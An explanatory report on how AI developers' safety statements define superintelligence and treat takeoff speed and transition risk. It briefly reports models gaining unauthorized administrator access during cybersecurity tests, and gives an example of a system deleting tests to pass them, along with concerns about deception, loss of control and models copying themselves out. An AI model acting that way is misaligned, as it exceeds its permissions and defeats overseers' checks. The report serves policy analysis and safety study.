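# How AI developers' safety statements treat superintelligence and the transition to it

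## The statements, their authors and the terms they use

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it and have written a great deal about how they expect it to arrive, what could go wrong on the way and what they intend to do about it. Their safety statements include charters, essays by chief executives, research plans, internal rules and pledges to governments.

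Most of this writing comes from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability so far. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and now runs a for-profit business under its chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Meta, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI, and Alibaba and other Chinese developers have published less on the subject. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has published very little.

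### Why the developers' words carry weight

Developers see new systems before anyone else does, and outsiders depend on what developers choose to report. While preparing for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic, which ran the tests itself, said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Government testing somewhat reduces outsiders' dependence on developers. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind,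 Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Developers also choose how fast to develop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on what builders and governments decide, rather than being fixed. If Amodei is right, a developer's account of its intentions is evidence about how large the risk is.

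The same companies have a great deal of money at stake. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a day in September 2026 when a leaked Anthropic prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company in this position has good reason to reassure customers, regulators and investors. It also has reason to impress them, since claiming that its product may soon outthink everyone implies that the market for it is very large.

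Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard it is to separate these motives from sincere belief. The company devoted more than 90 pages to risk factors, about 70,000 words compared with Meta's 15,600, and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) also highlighted that phrase in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company conceded that competition might push capabilities ahead of its safety measures. Mills called these the wildest IPO risk factors in history. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic was playing the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and describing alignment as a fairly ordinary engineering problem. Both readings can be right, because a warning may be extraordinary for a prospectus and still mild compared with what people in the field say elsewhere. Either way,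 the warning is weak evidence of what the company believes, because naming a risk in a prospectus also protects the issuer if investors later sue.

Some of the statements present a company's commercial interests as part of its case for safety. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic describes itself as making a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the front. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, add that commercial success is "central to our mission" because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, attributes the same belief to the company's founders. The Decoder's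 *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* suggests in its title that the principles are also self-serving, and Altman does explain OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, on relatively small revenue, by a belief in universal prosperity. These arguments may still be right, but a company has reason to publish a case for its own existence whether or not the case is sound, so its appearance in a safety statement is weak evidence for it.

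### Five kinds of statement, and how far each binds

Charters and mission statements make the broadest promises. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. Courts enforce ordinary fiduciary duties, but humanity cannot sue to enforce this one. Companies can also rewrite their missions. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the cut to the 2024 version, in which OpenAI deleted nearly everything except a sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The change is less dramatic than it sounds, because that sentence closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, which also lacked the word "safely".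 The Charter stated OpenAI's commitment to safe AGI separately from the mission.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside stockholders' financial interests. Its certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this structure gives the board "legal latitude", which protects directors who give up profit for safety but does not oblige them to do so. The trust is a separate body with a role in choosing directors. By Mowshowitz's reading of the IPO filing, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule it.

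Leaders' essays bind their authors least, though it is not always clear whether the leader or the company is speaking. Amodei publishes on a personal website and opens the November 2026 essay with memories of starting out as a biologist, then switches to "we" and announces steps that Anthropic has taken. Altman signs *Our principles* (2026), but it appears on OpenAI's site and uses "we" throughout. In it, Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, so readers can hold the company to announcing a change but hardly to the principles themselves. Euronews (2026) pointed out that the new text omits the 2018 promise to step aside for a safer rival. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of *Claude's Constitution*, but as a statement by Anthropic, and it is written mainly for Claude, because the company uses it in training to shape how the model behaves.

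A technical safety plan describes the research that a developer hopes will keep advanced systems under control. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a long example. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is shorter and more general. In it, the company calls its principles a "current snapshot" and admits that some of its beliefs may be wrong. One of those principles is defense in depth, which means stacking safeguards so that an accident could happen only if all of them failed. A company that publishes such a plan commits to a line of work, but it breaks no promise if the work fails or if it changes direction. The plan also gives outsiders something definite enough to criticize.

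Safety frameworks are stricter because developers write them as conditions: if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place before the company goes further. But the developer typically sets the conditions, runs the tests, reads the results and amends the document. OpenAI calls revision a "built-in principle" of its framework, on the grounds that particular safety methods go out of date. California law has provided some outside enforcement since January 2026 by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it or face fines.

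Joint commitments usually involve a government. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* records that a group of companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practice. Eight more companies made commitments to the White House in September, including internal and external security testing before release, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

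President Trump obtained the most recent set on September 29, 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
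- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, as Basu reported. Still, a joint pledge makes it harder for a signatory to excuse a lapse by pointing to rivals who promised nothing.

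### The main documents by date

- April 2018: OpenAI, *OpenAI Charter* (charter).
- February 2023: OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (company statement of strategy).
- July 2023: voluntary commitments to the White House, with a second group of companies in September (joint commitment).
- September 2023: Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first version (safety framework).
- December 2023: OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, first version (safety framework).
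- May 2024: Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, first version (safety framework).
- May 2024: *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, from 16 developers at a summit in Seoul (joint commitment).
- March 2025: OpenAI, *How we think about safety and alignment* (technical safety plan).
- April 2025: Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (technical safety plan).
- January 2026: Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution*, current form (mission, and guidance for the model).
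- April 2026: Altman, *Our principles* (leader's essay on the company site).
- September 2026: *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* (joint commitment).
- November 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (leader's essay with company announcements).

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. For example, a single system might keep a firm's accounts, write its software and plan its laboratory experiments about as well as its employees. Definitions vary even within one company. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a test of what a system can do in a job. Five years later OpenAI wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans", which sets no such test. Superintelligence is beyond AGI, but developers disagree about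 how far. The word also has an official American use unrelated to capability. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and to act on acceptable values. If a programmer asks a system to make a piece of software pass its tests and the system deletes the tests, that is a small failure of alignment, because the system has met the literal request but defeated its purpose.

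Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. For example, a model might discover a cheaper way to train models, and a successor trained that way might find the next improvement sooner. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that this loop is the core of the business plan. A month later, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement.

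Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff would be fast if AI matched the best human researchers in January and far surpassed them by summer, and slow if the same change took 15 years. The transition is broader than takeoff and covers the whole change from today's AI to a world with superintelligence, including what happens to people and institutions along the way. For example, AI might change the job market in one year while a legislature needs three to reform unemployment insurance.

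### Where the idea of transition risk comes from

Transition risk is the risk of harm during the transition to superintelligence, however good the eventual outcome might be. Researchers debated the speed of takeoff well before the companies wrote about it. Among the developers' statements, the worry about transition risk appears as early as the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. *Planning for AGI and beyond* later developed this worry into an argument.

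OpenAI expected powerful AI to greatly speed up every kind of progress. It argued that people and governments need time to understand such systems, experience their benefits and harms, adapt the economy and write regulations. They cannot do all of this in advance, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far. OpenAI concluded that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one, and that releasing successively stronger systems would achieve this by letting society learn while the stakes are still fairly low. It most wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

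Further on, OpenAI discussed AGI that could speed up its own development. It expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if the transition started slowly. It thought "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe", so developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Even if the technical problem of alignment were solved, OpenAI added, society might need the extra time to adapt.

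OpenAI's remedy for the early years was to release systems step by step, which it could do alone. The speed it worried about most would come at the end, and its remedy for that depended on its competitors. The company also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, but it set no threshold for deciding when that had happened.

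Anthropic's mission is to ensure "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution. OpenAI's mission mentions only the result, AGI that benefits everyone. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* states the aim loosely, as helping the transition "go well", but Askell and Carlsmith also give a minimum, which is that humanity avoids mistakes it cannot recover from, even if it doesn't get everything right. This is less demanding than the standard OpenAI's 2023 reasoning implies. A decade of mass unemployment followed by a full recovery would meet Askell and Carlsmith's minimum, but people and institutions would not have had the time to adapt that OpenAI wanted them to have.

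## What developers mean by superintelligence

Developers use the word "superintelligence" in very different ways, so how much they commit to in a promise about it depends on what they mean. Some compare a system's abilities with people's, while others are more concerned with whom the system will serve.

### How far beyond people

OpenAI defines superintelligence loosely. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Sutskever and their co-founder Greg Brockman, described it as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. A system could meet only one of these criteria. It might beat specialists in most fields but do only one person's work, or it might be mediocre but match a corporation's output by running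 as a million copies. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted that the founders had not defined the term further.

Two months later OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence. In a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI says it used the word instead of "AGI" "to stress a much higher capability level". It did not know how fast the technology would develop, so it chose to work on the harder problem. It worried that people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that losing control of them could lead to humanity's disempowerment or extinction. It treated misuse and economic disruption as separate work. Earlier that year OpenAI had also worried about an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence.

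Google DeepMind's researchers were more exact. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system on its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do, and on its performance, meaning how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. An essay-writing system, for instance, competes only against people who are fluent in the language. There are five levels of performance:

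- emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better;
- competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult;
- expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults;
- exceptional: at least at the 99th percentile;
- superhuman: better than everyone.

Morris and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general system at the superhuman level. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is superhuman but narrow, so it is not ASI. They place the 2023 version of ChatGPT at the emerging level.

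Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works by itself. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but designers still choose how much to allow. In principle, a superintelligence could work as a consultant that acts only when someone calls on it. Morris and colleagues link different risks to different levels on the two scales. They expect job losses at the expert level of ability and worry that systems at the top two levels might deceive their operators. They associate misalignment and concentrated power with full autonomy. The order in which a system acquires skills also matters, they argue, because a system that became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

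The Google DeepMind scheme is weakest on generality, because Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count or how many of them a system must master. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer five grades of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts their objection that the Google DeepMind scheme makes a system either narrow or general.

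In June 2026, another Google DeepMind group, which included two of the same researchers, proposed a much more demanding definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. It compares an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with tens of thousands of hypothetical, well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. The ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

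A system slightly better than the best individual at everything would therefore count as an ASI under the 2023 definition but might not under the 2026 one. Running many copies of the system could bring it closer to the 2026 definition, because Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. They also caution that physics and the difficulty of some computations would keep an ASI from being all-knowing or all-powerful.

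### A country of geniuses

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" because, he says, the usual words carry "sci-fi baggage and hype". Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* quotes this reason and replies that his own definition will sound very much like science fiction to almost everyone outside the field. Amodei repeats that definition from an earlier essay in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it works on its own for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots remotely. Its owner can run millions of copies, separately or together, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

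This definition depends heavily on the number of copies and their speed. If a million copies each work ten times as fast as a person, they do ten million person-years of work in a year, provided that the job divides up neatly and nothing has to wait for a slow experiment. However, Amodei is inconsistent about the speed. Later in the essay, he says that AI systems are hundreds of times faster than people, but in the same sentence he says that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

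Amodei asks what a national security adviser would fear if a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in about 2027. The country might be hostile. Terrorists might use some of its inhabitants as mercenaries, and a dictator or company might use all of them to seize power. Even a peaceful country might put much of the world out of work, and the speed of change might destabilize societies in ways that are harder to foresee.

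This covers more ground than OpenAI's 2023 posts did, and it explains why Amodei worries about both who controls AI and whether anyone can control it. But the comparison makes AI look like a foreign power with uniformly brilliant citizens. Amodei writes that this all-round ability is the level that raises civilizational concerns. However, a system with a few extraordinary skills and some poor ones could do great damage without meeting the definition. The phrase also describes a product well. Quartz wrote that the essay might be sincere but "also reads as a positioning statement" for Anthropic.

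### Personal, humanist and official superintelligence

Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, describes what superintelligence would do for its owner, such as helping them reach their goals, create things and be a better friend. It would probably do this through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. The letter does not specify how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligence. Zuckerberg contrasts his vision with that of others in the industry who, he writes, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on a dole.

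The contrast draws attention to concentrated power and mass unemployment. The letter mentions other dangers only as unspecified "novel safety concerns" and a need for care about what Meta makes open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took the need for care as a sign that Meta might release less of its technology openly. The letter does not mention loss of control or the possibility that some owners will have terrible goals.

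"Personal" is therefore a promise about access. Meta could give everyone an assistant and also rent the same model to an employer that wants to replace its staff. Memory and smart glasses may make a product more personal, but they do not limit what the underlying model can do.

Microsoft uses "humanist superintelligence" partly to describe a kind of system. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, says he wants systems that mostly keep to particular domains and have limited autonomy. One example is an AI system that diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases, while doctors diagnosed about 20% at best. Suleyman expects narrower systems to be easier to contain and align. An outsider could test these limits by checking, for example, whether a diagnostic system can also write malware or order drugs without a doctor's approval.

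Suleyman is less strict elsewhere in the essay. He also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be productive, which is not a narrow domain. He defines superintelligence as going far beyond human performance, but describes medical superintelligence as "expert level performance" in diagnosis, along with strong planning and prediction.

The rest of "humanist" is Suleyman's promise that this AI will be subordinate, controllable and always on humanity's side. He also writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe, so for now "controllable" describes what Microsoft hopes to build. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

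The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Microsoft published in September 2026, turns some of this into rules for models. The 37-page draft should guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Two of its rules are that a model must accept shutdown and that it must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Testers can check the second by giving a model a task it can finish only by breaking a rule. In 2026 the draft was still a statement of intent, because Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

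The US government uses the term more broadly than any company does. Trump's September order renaming AI gives improving capabilities as the reason and calls them "a new era of Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump had earlier complained that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake". Because the new name applies to the whole technology, including both spam filters and systems that can outthink every scientist, it doesn't distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones.

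| Definition | Ability | Autonomy | Speed and copies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, OpenAI, 2023 | Above experts in most domains | No level given | Output of a large corporation | Open |
| ASI, Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Above every person on a wide range of tasks | Separate scale | No figure | Open |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Above tens of thousands of coordinated experts | No level given | About ten times faster; may be millions of copies | Open |
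| Powerful AI, Amodei, 2026 | Above Nobel winners in most relevant fields | Works alone for up to weeks | 10 to 100 times human speed; millions of copies | Open |
| Personal superintelligence, Meta, 2025 | No level given | No level given | One for each person | The owner's goals |
| Humanist superintelligence, Suleyman, 2025 | Expert or better, mostly in particular domains | Limited | No figure | Service to humanity |
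| Super Intelligence, US order, 2026 | Any | Any | Any | Open |

### A model that proves theorems and makes up facts

AI systems of 2026 are a hard case for these definitions because their abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues list some of the year's results. AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, with a machine-checked proof that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). AI also proposed a proof, in a form that software can check, for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. In the Linux operating system, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws that could give users more control over a machine than they should have, and drafted repairs. Suppose one model can do all of this but often makes up a date or legal citation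 when asked for one it does not know.

Whether the model meets OpenAI's 2023 description depends on how one counts domains. It beats experts in mathematics and computer security, but in law it invents cases, which would soon get a clerk dismissed. Whether it meets Amodei's definition is also debatable. Proving unsolved theorems is one of the examples in that definition, but so is asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.

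Morris and colleagues would probably not call the model an ASI, because they treat knowing when to ask for help as a key requirement for generality, and that depends on a system knowing the limits of its own abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, include this kind of self-knowledge, which psychologists call metacognition, among ten faculties they would test. They would present the results as a profile, perhaps with a peak for reasoning and a dip for metacognition. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do. But they found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, so an evaluator might miss a weakness there.

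The choice of comparison group also matters. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. A model that is better at law than 99% of the general public may still be worse than most lawyers.

The model's work on Linux seems to fit Microsoft's definition quite well, as an example of superhuman ability in a particular domain. This is a problem for Suleyman's argument that narrower systems are easier to contain. A system that only found ways into computers would be very narrow and very dangerous. Limits on its autonomy would help, but only as long as its operators wanted them.

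In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that AI does not have to match or exceed every human ability to be very useful or very dangerous, because "it just needs to surpass enough of them". The label "superintelligence" may therefore matter less than it seems. He also expects AI's abilities to stay uneven, because current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others. He adds that as systems overtake people in more areas, it becomes harder to tell how capable they are.

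The example of the guessing model supports Pachocki's point. Guessing does little harm when something else catches the mistakes. Proof-checking software rejects a bad proof, and an attacker whose first 50 attempts to break into a network fail can try again. A patient who asks about a dose may have no such check. Guessing therefore makes the model less useful in medicine but not much less dangerous in a hacker's hands. AI may become dangerous well before any system is superhuman at everything.

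Because AI systems are uneven in what they can do, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes basing policy on three specific abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It points out that a system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. Specific abilities are a better basis for rules than a general label, though a short list can miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to include. The paper reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than people at virtually all tasks.

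### Checking a promise about superintelligence

To check a promise, an outsider has to know which systems it covers and who decides whether a system qualifies. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for governing superintelligence called for an international authority to inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources, and for companies to be free of such regulation below it, but did not say where the threshold should be. OpenAI suggested tracking computing power, which is easier to measure than capability. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a limit on computing power set in 2023 would by 2026 allow models that would have needed about 27 times the limit when it was set.

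In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, and set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. An auditor could check the computing commitment against the company's records, but it would be much harder to check whether OpenAI had reached its goal. OpenAI said a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety community. That is a sensible standard, but researchers could disagree about whether OpenAI had met it simply because they meant different things by "superintelligence". A method that works on a system slightly smarter than its supervisors might fail on one that outperforms a whole research field.

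Even Google DeepMind's more careful levels leave a developer some choice about whether to say its system has reached one. Morris and colleagues write that to show a system has not reached a level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A company could truthfully cite its model's invented citations to avoid an obligation, and later cite the theorems the model has proved to attract investors. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing AGI definitions, found that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of systems and any revision of the levels all remain tied to Google DeepMind, with no fixed procedure for changing them. If a developer instead promises that its models will accept shutdown, anyone with access to one can test the promise by trying to shut it down.

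## Whether continuous progress means gradual and safe progress

Developers often describe AI progress as continuous and treat this as a reason to expect a manageable transition. Progress is continuous if it makes no large jumps away from its earlier trend, and gradual if it is slow enough for people and institutions to adapt. Neither property guarantees safety, which also depends on what the systems can do and whether the safeguards are ready.

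Continuous progress can still be too fast to be safe, as an epidemic shows. If the number of patients doubles every three days, the curve is smooth and easy to extrapolate, but a hospital with 50 beds and 10 patients will still run out of beds within nine days. The forecast helps only if the hospital can add beds fast enough.

Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, complained in 2026 that talk of a "slow takeoff" makes it easy to bring in other assumptions without stating them, such as that alignment will be much easier or that people will have recognized the danger. Larsen would rather people gave dates for particular milestones, such as the automation of all AI research, and the time between them. One reader replied that "fast" and "slow" are bad names, but that the difference between smooth and sharp progress is real and has divided people in AI safety for about ten years.

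### The older argument about a sudden leap

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the statistician I. J. Good's 1959 prediction that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosion". Good also thought that no machine would be really useful until it was close to that point, so very little time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many. He was wrong about usefulness, since by 2023 a great many people were using ChatGPT, which Google DeepMind researchers placed at the lowest of their five levels of performance.

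Later writers gave other reasons to expect a leap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that AI would become much more valuable as it reached human level, which would attract more funding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed five factors in 2008: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and unknown unknowns. Cycles and recursion are the feedback loops behind recursive self-improvement.

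Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the best-known case against a leap in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". Christiano argued that before anyone builds AI that transforms the world, someone will have built slightly worse AI that is already changing the world a great deal. Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world's economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Larsen calls this test arbitrary. "Slow" is also a strange word for it, because doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Christiano was predicting plenty of warning, but there could still be little time to act on it.

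AI Impacts, a research group, developed a way to measure continuity. Its researchers extrapolate the past trend and check whether a new observation fits. If it doesn't, they measure the jump by how many years the old trend would have taken to reach the same point. They searched the history of technology and found several jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. Katja Grace, who led the work, nevertheless concluded that the chance of such a jump in AI was fairly low, and that the arguments for treating AI as fundamentally different from other technologies were not compelling.

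The AI Impacts test for continuous progress doesn't limit how fast that progress can be. A technology that has always doubled in power every week passes the test if it doubles again next week.

### OpenAI's two worlds

In its March 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI drew a conclusion about safety from the view that AI progress is continuous. It wrote that it used to picture AGI arriving in a "discontinuous moment", when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expected the first AGI to be one in a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last.

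OpenAI had already changed its mind by 2023, when it called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Its 2025 statement, which The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* treated as a significant revision, added an explicit account of how a safety-minded developer should behave if progress is sudden and if it is continuous.

According to OpenAI, if AI progress is discontinuous, developers can only practice for the moment when AGI arrives. They learn about safety by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it first held back its GPT-2 language model. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing a system "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI thought this explained why people in the field disagreed so sharply about the release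 of ChatGPT. People who expected a jump saw the release as bad for safety, while others saw a chance to learn because they expected smooth progress.

This reasoning requires not only continuous progress but also enough time for the developer to learn from one system before the next arrives, and lessons that still apply when it does. Further down the same page, OpenAI partly concedes that the lessons may not carry over. It describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and it is wary of assuming that current training methods produce aligned systems by default. It also says that AI has grown steadily more useful over the years, which has let the world get used to it gradually, but it does not say how long the intervals between future systems will be.

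The Decoder also noticed that learning from systems in use suits the commercial strategy of OpenAI, which sells access to its models.

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives a MIRI researcher's own views and not the institute's, accuses OpenAI of "doublespeak" about the pace of AI. OpenAI calls AI progress "continuous", but also says that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and that the transformation will start within a few years. The researcher argues that "continuous" in its usual forecasting sense fits this badly, because a change that large would depend on new processes such as recursive self-improvement, not on existing trends carrying on. It wouldn't be reassuring either, since predicting an insane situation does not make it safe. If OpenAI instead means "slow and gradual",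 the researcher says, it is contradicting its own forecast.

The MIRI author suspects that OpenAI has no consistent position that would justify what it is doing. In this view, OpenAI's decisions would have been dangerously misguided by its own earlier standards, so it needs to have changed its mind about something. This is speculation about motive, and the page in question doesn't provide enough evidence to settle it.

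The charge of contradiction is only partly fair. OpenAI wrote that the transformation would start within a few years and gave no date for its end, so it did not predict five centuries of change within a few years. But the author is right that OpenAI never explains how fast it expects progress to be, or why its view changed. Its 2023 statement was clearer about speed, because it allowed for a quick finish after a slow start. A reader of only the 2025 page could easily conclude that continuous progress rules out a quick finish.

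### Google DeepMind's assumption leaves out the calendar

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with the inputs to AI development, which are computing power (compute), research effort and data. They do not assume that capabilities will rise this way over calendar time.

Suppose that every tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount of capability. If people need five years to increase their effort tenfold, and automated researchers can do it in five months, then capability will rise 12 times as fast over time, but at the same rate as before relative to each tenfold increase in effort. Shah and colleagues think that AI with expert skill in machine learning research could well cause a large jump in capability over time. They say that their assumption would still hold, because research effort would have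 jumped too.

Under Google DeepMind's definition of continuous progress, recursive self-improvement can be an extension of existing trends, which addresses the MIRI author's objection that it isn't. But progress can be continuous in this sense and still change the world frighteningly fast, so calling it continuous is no reassurance about its speed.

Google DeepMind's plan still relies heavily on the assumption that progress is continuous. If so, safeguards need to withstand only the abilities that could plausibly arrive over the next several increases in scale, rather than any conceivable ability. Researchers can test their methods on each system and find out where they were wrong. They can also prepare for capabilities they see coming, for example by improving their detection of misuse before models become better at hacking, or by strengthening the sealed environments in which they run models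 before any model can copy itself out.

Without some predictability, this approach would fail. Shah and colleagues say that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, and that at the extreme no company could afford adequate protection. They can live with surprises that stay within certain limits:

- A surprise must not be too large. A model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step.
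- Surprises must be rare enough for developers to handle each one at reasonable cost.
- A surprise should affect a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses limit what it can do with it.

The limit on generality is the least reassuring, because some narrow skills are dangerous on their own. A model that suddenly became excellent at breaking into computers might do serious harm with few other abilities, particularly if a skilled criminal supplied what it lacked.

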